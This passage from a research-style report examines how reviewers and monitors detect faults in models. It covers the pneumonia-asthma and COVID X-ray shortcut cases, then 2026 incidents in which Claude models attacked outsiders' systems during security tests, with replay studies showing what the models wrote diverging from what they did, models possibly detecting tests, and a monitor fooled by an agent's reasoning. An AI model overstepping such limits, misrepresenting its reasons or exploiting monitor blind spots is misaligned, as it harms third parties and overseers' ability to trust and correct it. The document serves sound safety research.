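Records of ordinary work give some idea of what happens over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Between reviewers' least and most experienced stages, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good, but the paper treats the drop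 in comments as a sign that they were also checking less carefully.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, but that this knowledge was not associated with more careful approval of agents' actions. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

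An organisation can test its own reviewers by slipping artificial failures into the stream of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Real failures may be harder to recognise than artificial ones, as with planted tests of the monitor itself.

### The missing experiment on auditors

None of these experiments tested whether an expert given a complete monitor could tell if it contained a shortcut. The evidence that experts can find one consists of reported successes, such as the bathroom weight and the formatting feature that Anthropic's researchers found in their probe. People seldom report the faults that a reader overlooked.

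A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train many monitors on a few positive examples each, and plant a shortcut in the training data for half of them, such as a server name shared by every known break-in. Some security engineers would examine the monitors themselves, and others would see only the test results. The researchers would then count how many faulty and how many sound monitors each group rejected.

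Both counts matter. The earlier monitor had only a 37 per cent chance of being sound, even though it caught all five known break-ins. Suppose an engineer now reads and passes it, and that such engineers wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound monitors.

| Share of faulty monitors that engineers reject | Probability that a monitor they pass is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 90% | 84% |

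Reading adds nothing if engineers reject faulty monitors no more often than sound ones, but if they catch nine in ten of the faulty ones, reading helps the developer more than any further test on the same five break-ins could. No published experiment shows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

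## Case reports: single failures traced to a cause

Without an experiment on auditors, the evidence consists of detailed accounts of single failures traced to a cause. One case can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. For example, if one monitor has an excellent test score and contains a dangerous rule, then a good score doesn't rule out dangerous rules.

Even a large search may not yield a usable incident rate. Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, but these came from security tests, training runs and many other kinds of work, so four divided by 481 million is not the rate for any one of them. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The large scan found all four again, but the investigators already knew about them. Even if the four were a fair sample of serious incidents, finding all of them would only show that the scan's recall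 was above 47 per cent.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. They trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. For every model, fewer than 1.5 per cent of patients had died among the 30 per cent of test patients it rated safest. The eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other over the whole range the researchers examined.

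*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the pneumonia project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same data had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the rule. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

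Suppose 11 per cent of all patients die, and that 6 per cent of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care but 20 per cent would die if sent home. A model that gives asthmatic patients a risk of 6 per cent matches the records and will be accurate for test patients from the same hospitals. But the hospital wants to know the risk for patients it sends home, and the model badly underestimates that risk for asthmatic patients because treatment altered the labels, as it also does with sepsis alerts. More labelled records would only make the estimate of 6 per cent more precise.

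The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and judged it too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they were more worried that it might contain similar errors that no rule had revealed, so they chose logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, 10.9 per cent of whom had died, with an additive model:

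log odds of death = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve, learned from the data, for one of 46 variables, and each fᵢⱼ is a small map for one of ten pairs of variables. A doctor can look through all 56 graphs one at a time.

| Model | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |
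| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosting | 0.849 |

With roughly 1,000 deaths in the training data, the readable model was at least as accurate as the forest and boosting. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and the graph showed this clearly.

An expert can correct the graph by hand. Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 and a patient's other terms give a risk of 10 per cent. Asthma then lowers the predicted risk to 6.3 per cent. Setting the term to zero returns the risk to 10 per cent, and setting it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15.5 per cent. The other graphs do not change. A network spreads the effect of asthma over many weights, so nobody can edit it this way.

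The expert can't learn the right value from the records, because they contain few if any asthmatic patients whom doctors treated like other patients. The correction is a guess by someone who knows the disease. It may also be incomplete, since a related variable such as wheezing can reflect part of the same effect.

The doctors noticed the asthma rule only because they already knew the right answer. In the additive model, a history of chest pain also lowered the risk. That may be another effect of faster treatment, but a doctor could also think of reasons why the risk would really be lower, and the graph can't show which explanation is right. A reader who trusts intuition in such cases will sometimes delete a true finding. Reading a model therefore works best for finding errors that contradict something well established, and the asthma rule is an unusually clear example.

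The case is also weaker evidence against opaque models than people often assume. An engineer could have switched "asthma" from yes to no in every record and seen how the network's predicted risks changed. The engineer could easily have repeated this for all 46 named variables and given doctors a list of the results. The check could miss effects that depend on several variables at once, but it would very likely have exposed the asthma effect. It is much less useful when the inputs are pixels or activations, which nobody can meaningfully switch one at a time.

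### Chest X-rays that gave away their source

In 2020, many research groups trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Public images of the new disease were scarce, so the groups often took positives from one collection and negatives from another, sometimes from before the pandemic. If every positive comes from hospital A and every negative from hospital B, a network that recognises the hospital will have an AUC of 1 on held-out images from the same two collections, but could do no better than chance at hospital C.

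DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere. This drop showed that the networks generalised poorly, but it didn't identify the cause.

To find the cause, they first made heatmaps. These often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the image edges and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. To learn what mattered about these areas, they trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images as positives and the reverse. The redrawn images had altered markers and borders. Finally, they edited images by hand, for example by exchanging the markers, and checked whether the scores changed.

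Heatmaps were useful to DeGrave and colleagues, who were looking for a fault across many images and could test each suspicion with an edited image. But heatmaps did little for the clinicians in the Michigan experiment, who were working with biased models and had to diagnose one patient at a time.

Someone without medical training could recognise this shortcut, because a letter on the film is not a symptom. A subtler shortcut would have been harder to recognise. For instance, hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, so a network might rely on posture. Its prediction would then be based on the patient's body but could still be wrong about the disease. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because that hospital also X-rays its sickest patients in bed. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that even good results on outside data don't prove that a network has learned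 the disease, and they want developers to examine how a network makes its predictions before hospitals use it.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020. They screened these for relevance and quality, examined the remaining 62 in detail, and judged that none had produced a model fit for clinical use. Some studies had used X-rays of children aged one to five as negative examples and X-rays of adults as positive ones, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. Others had used datasets that combined older datasets under a new name, which can put the same image in both the training and the test data.

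The result of none out of 62 is a rate, but it measures the quality of the studies. A network from a badly designed study may still have learned some real signs of disease, and Roberts and colleagues did not examine the inner workings of the 62 models to check.

### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

The pneumonia network and the X-ray networks were faulty monitors. In the AI incidents of 2026, the main fault was in the agents being monitored, though one monitor was also faulty.

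Anthropic's four incidents happened in security tests that required Claude models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into outsiders' systems. In a separate incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team first noticed unusual data transfers, so the alarm came from network traffic rather than from reading the transcripts.

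In July, after a first reading of its own transcripts, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet around them was simulated. By September, it had withdrawn this explanation, having concluded that its reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written.

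The investigators changed their minds after replaying the incidents. To replay an incident, they cut off the transcript shortly before a harmful action, change one fact in what remains, and let the model continue from there. A second language model makes up the results of any commands, so nothing reaches a real system, and a third judges whether the agent took the harmful action. The investigators repeat this many times with and without the change. Some of their results for three of the four incidents follow.

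| Model | Fact changed | Went ahead without the change | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
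| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced by an invented one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that opened with a statement that the target was real | 86% | 0% |

The comparison in the last row is with replays whose reasoning opened with a neutral sentence. Almost all of the 23 per cent for Opus 4.7 involved reading pages or data without changing anything.

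These replays point to different causes for incidents that look alike in a summary. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged access, so its behaviour changed when it saw evidence that access was forbidden, but not when it saw evidence that the company was real. When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real internet, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead just as often. It dropped its original plan in every replay only when it was told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

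Another comparison suggests that the earlier part of the transcript biased Mythos 5's reading of the evidence. The investigators showed each command result from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly described about 1 per cent of them that way during the incident.

Where the information appears also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own steps followed the reminder. This may explain a result from AISI that seems to conflict with the effect of the blunt statement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the software-project incident from a summary of the agent's earlier work, adding up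 to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued or prepared the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

They also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the test's limits, but it still attacked when they let it continue. Six of the seven models in their main comparison showed some gap between what they answered and what they did. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap. So a developer who tests an agent by interviewing it can get a reassuring answer that depends on how the question is worded.

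### What the activations added

Anthropic also checked Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model did not write down. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It linked activations to words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text. A second tool describes activations in a paragraph of text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the description contained a signal that the environment was real, though the surrounding text did not.

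Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. The second tool can produce false statements, and some of its output has an innocent explanation. For example, it described the model as building a justification for continuing when the model was writing an argument for continuing. In the internal research model, the investigators found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on. As a check, they also examined answers in which it agreed to stop, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation.

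Researchers don't know how often the tool is wrong, because they lack confirmed cases of a model writing the opposite of what it represented internally as true. Replays show what changes a model's behaviour without relying on its self-reports, but they don't establish whether the model was being deceptive.

### A monitor that believed the explanation

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One was a prompted monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, with a second stage that filters its flags. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated and the activity as allowed. When the investigators gave it only the instructions, commands and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

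Human fact-checkers who could read an assistant's reasoning also did worse on the sentences it had misjudged. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident, probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, since the commands and results alone did not reveal it. The two incidents show that a monitor can miss failures either because it sees the reasoning or because it doesn't, but they don't show which problem will matter more often. A developer could run both versions and send reviewers anything that either one flags, though this would produce more false positives.

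### How often, and why

Both organisations built simulated tests to get from a few incidents to something like a rate, but the results depend heavily on the test's design. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 artificial scenarios and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and Opus 5, a newer Claude model, in 1 per cent. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its software was set up to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 did worse in both tests, but at most one of the two figures for Opus 5 can be its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, and perhaps neither is.

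Newer models may also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that AISI was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Later Claude models raised this possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is due to models detecting the test.

The cause in training is also uncertain, and Anthropic found no single root cause. However, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits reasoned in a less biased way. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Some of these exercises reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out an early set of them.

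### Replays as labelled cases

Replays can also supply training examples for a monitor. The developer with three confirmed break-ins could restart each one 100 times from just before the harmful step. Some replays will end in a break-in and others with the agent stopping. Both kinds contain the same server name, the same software tool and nearly the same text, so a monitor trained on them can't use these to tell them apart. Engineers would otherwise have to write the matching harmless examples by hand. The investigators at AISI and Anthropic used replays to look for causes, so their results don't show how well a monitor trained this way would work.

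Three hundred replays are worth far less than 300 break-ins. Anthropic notes that further samples from the same point in a transcript add little precision, because they resemble each other. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With K incidents, m replays of each, and a correlation of ρ between the monitor's results on two replays of the same incident, the replays are worth about

K·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

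independent cases. For three break-ins, 100 replays of each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.9. A thousand replays of each would bring it to 6.0. If the monitor flags every break-in among 300 such replays, its recall on new incidents is above roughly 60 per cent, whereas someone who took them for 300 separate break-ins would report 99 per cent. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth 28 cases. But the developer can't estimate the correlation well from three incidents, and can't estimate it at all if the monitor never misses.

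New scenarios raise K, which replays cannot do. AISI's 100 scenarios are all different situations, but one automated procedure wrote them, and they may share features that real incidents lack. A monitor could also learn to recognise the style of the simulator's invented results. A language model assigned the labels, and the investigators could only partly check them. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited replays more than any absolute percentage, because the grader's errors should affect both kinds of replay about equally.

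Most replays also begin after the agent has started to go wrong. They suit a monitor that has to stop a break-in under way, but are poor material for one that should notice the first step towards it.

### What exposed each fault

In the pneumonia case, the team found the problem by reading a rule-based model that they weren't considering using. The rules revealed a problem in the data that was a reason to distrust every model trained on them. A developer could likewise fit a short rule list to the three break-ins and ask a security engineer to read it, even if a neural network or a prompted monitor will do the monitoring. The rule list may miss shortcuts that only the other monitor can use, such as a pattern in the activations.

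In the X-ray case, a drop in AUC on labelled images from other hospitals revealed a problem, which probing tools and edited images then located. Someone with only five positives, all from one hospital, would not have seen that drop and would have had to start with the heatmaps. In the agent incidents, the most readable evidence was the model's own account of its reasons. This account misled a monitor and, at first, the investigators, who later corrected it using replays.

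In all three cases, people supplied a fact that the data did not contain. Doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma, researchers knew that the letters on an X-ray have nothing to do with disease, and the investigators knew that the internet was real. Someone with such knowledge may notice an error when reading a rule, even if they weren't looking for one, whereas editing an image or running a replay tests a suspicion they already have.

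A developer can also restart an agent a hundred times from the moment before a break-in, with and without a notice that access is forbidden, to test whether the notice changes what the agent does. Nobody outside is at risk as long as the replays have no connection to the internet. Researchers could not have run a similar experiment on the pneumonia patients, because no hospital could have sent those with asthma home to see how many died.
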